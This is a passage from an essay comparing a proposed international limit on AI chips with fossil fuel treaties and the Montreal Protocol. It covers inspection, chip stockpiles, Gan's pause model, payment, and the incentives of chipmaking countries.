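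Critics also worry that a government with the power to decide who may use AI chips could withhold them from its opponents, and that two governments acting together could do this to the rest of the world. Under Plan A, chips would eventually contain software that let either China or the United States stop the chips from working.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that chip factories and data centres would face rules much like those for makers and sellers of addictive medicines, who must register and submit to inspections. The blogger, who contributed to Plan A, accepts some drawbacks, including a ban on training new models that anyone can download and possibly a temporary tax on consumer devices. He also argues that without a deal, one company or government might end up with far more power.

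The comparison with medicines is a good answer to the fear that officials would search people's laptops, but a weaker answer to the fear of concentrated power, because controlling a tranquilliser factory gives a government no power over its rivals. If superintelligence is a few years away, as Plan A assumes, a race to build it could concentrate power more than the inspections would, but if it is decades away, governments would be taking on inspection powers long before they needed them.

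Krueger's plan would leave no AI chips to use, so it would largely avoid the need to monitor what people do with them, but everyone would also lose the chips' harmless uses. A treaty that preserves more of those uses needs closer inspection and gives the inspectors' governments more power.

### Fuel burns once, but chips run for years

A limit on new AI chips takes years to reduce the world's computing power because installed chips keep running. The table assumes that each chip lasts six years and that the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s. It also assumes that this total grows 2.5-fold a year, which means 12 million of the 20 million are from the past year.

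| New chips each year, in H100 equivalents | Installed after 3 years | Installed after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, 2.5-fold growth | 310 million | 4.9 billion |
| 12 million | 55 million | 72 million |
| 3.3 million | 29 million | 20 million |
| None | 19 million | 0 |

If governments banned all AI chip production, 94 percent of today's computing power would still be running three years later. If they froze production at its present rate, the total would more than triple. To hold the total at 20 million in the long run, they would have to cut annual production by almost three quarters. These figures do not account for better algorithms, which would let the remaining chips do more each year.

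A production limit alone would therefore be far too slow for anyone worried about the next few years. Governments would also have to switch off, buy back or monitor existing chips. This is possible, whereas nobody can cheaply collect the carbon dioxide from fuel already burned. Delaying a fuel treaty by ten years would add carbon dioxide that stays in the air for centuries, while the same delay on a chip treaty would leave many more chips to find. Most of those chips would be in large buildings, however, and governments could still turn them off.

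An agreement that restricts only the use of chips has the opposite weakness. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries. Both stop developing more powerful AI, but their installed computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the weaker country secretly resumed development at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up, giving the stronger country time to respond. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need less than six months, because it would have many more chips.

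In the main example, the two countries can sustain the pause for about 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause could not begin. These numbers come from an invented scenario, but the mechanism is plausible. A limit on new chips would slow the growth in computing power and give each country longer to catch the other cheating. Limits on production and on use would therefore work better together.

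### Consent, inspection and payment

| | Fossil fuel treaty | Total limit on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Governments whose consent matters most | Dozens, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia | The United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan |
| What inspectors would count | Coal, oil and gas leaving mines and wells | New chips, existing chips and possibly the work they do |
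| Who would expect payment | Exporting countries, especially poor ones | Chipmakers, toolmakers and chip owners, mostly in rich countries |

A chip treaty would need fewer signatures than a fossil fuel treaty, but Taiwan, whose signature it would need, probably could not sign because many governments, including China's, do not recognise it as a country. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's approach to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a member but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States.

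Inspectors could count new chips at a small number of factories, but existing chips would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect difficulty with those below 100. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of all chips, and that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

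The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 H100 equivalents today. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 somewhat weaker chips, so this is a lot of computing power if one country has most of it. The 1.5 percent estimate also looks optimistic compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents, which is more than 3 percent of the total. China's government could find many of the smuggled chips if it wanted to, but under a treaty it would also be best placed to hide them.

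Payment would be simpler under a chip treaty in one respect, because rich countries would mostly be paying their own companies. A fuel treaty would need them to send money abroad for decades, since some poorer countries depend on the income. Ghana's delegate said at Santa Marta that fossil fuels help pay for essential public services in Ghana. At COP31, according to the campaign, the EU's climate commissioner called talk of new money "dead in the water". If the US government took chips from their owners, the Constitution would entitle the owners to compensation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, companies could keep their chips, so governments would have less to pay for, but the owners would still lose money if they could no longer train large models.

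### The countries that could stop production profit most from it

Several countries each have far more power over the supply of AI chips than any country has over oil. The Dutch government could stop the supply of new EUV machines by closing ASML. Taiwan could stop most production of advanced processors, and South Korea could stop most production of high-bandwidth memory. The United States could do the most, because its rules already apply to factories abroad.

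These governments also have the most to lose, since companies such as TSMC and Nvidia make large profits on advanced chips. Many people in Taiwan believe the world's dependence on their factories makes other countries more likely to defend them. American companies lead in developing models. A chip version of the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance would be pointless if its members had little to give up. The countries that could make such an alliance effective would be giving up one of their most profitable industries and a military advantage.

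A moderate limit might be easier for chip companies to accept because it could raise their income, as OPEC's cuts sometimes do. If demand for chips had the elasticity of −0.4 used earlier for oil, a 20 percent cut in production would raise the price by about 75 percent and total revenue by about 40 percent. Companies that already owned many chips would also gain, because those chips would become more valuable. However, the real elasticity is unknown, and governments would collect much of the gain if they sold the permits. A limit tight enough to stop AI progress would probably also reduce demand, since developers buy so many chips partly because they expect better models.

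China, by contrast, makes few advanced chips and would gain from an agreement that stopped the United States from pulling further ahead. But it would have to either give up its attempt to build an independent chip industry or let foreign inspectors into it. A limit would work at first even without China's consent, because Chinese factories could replace only a little of the lost production, though they could replace much more after some years.

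### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have limited world production of a harmful input before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foams that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty first aimed to halve their use, but governments soon agreed to a full phase-out. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with help from a fund that paid to convert factories. Almost every country has joined.

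A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had about a quarter of the market, but CFCs brought in only around 2 percent of its revenue. It was also developing substitutes, which it could sell to the same customers at a higher price once CFCs were gone. DuPont had opposed early restrictions, but in 1986 it endorsed an international limit.

The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries that had not joined, and later stopped buying products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Factories in non-member countries therefore could not expand by supplying members, which prevented much of the leakage that weakens a drilling ban. The economist Scott Barrett, whose work Gan cites, argues that environmental treaties succeed when their terms give countries a reason to join and comply.

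The trade penalties used for CFCs would be hard to copy for fossil fuels. The countries at Santa Marta use a third of the world's fossil fuels and produce a fifth, so if they refused to buy from outsiders, they would have to do without at least 40 percent of what they use. For chips, penalties could be stronger than they were for CFCs. Scher and colleagues propose denying outsiders both chips and the machines to make them, and a country without ASML's machines could not easily make up the loss.

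From about 2013, factories in eastern China violated the Montreal Protocol by making one of the CFCs it had banned. Scientists noticed because the chemical's concentration in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been, and emissions dropped again after the Chinese government took action. A hidden chip factory or data centre would leave no such trace, so inspectors would have to find it by other means.

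Nvidia also has much more at stake than DuPont did, since data-centre products bring in about nine tenths of its revenue. The nearest equivalent to DuPont's substitutes would be a chip that runs finished models well but cannot help train new ones. Under Plan A, makers of consumer devices would similarly redesign their chips to be useless for AI training. If Nvidia could sell such a chip to data centres, it might keep many of its customers under a treaty. But engineers would first have to make the restriction hard to remove, and developers could still use the chips to run AI systems that do research.
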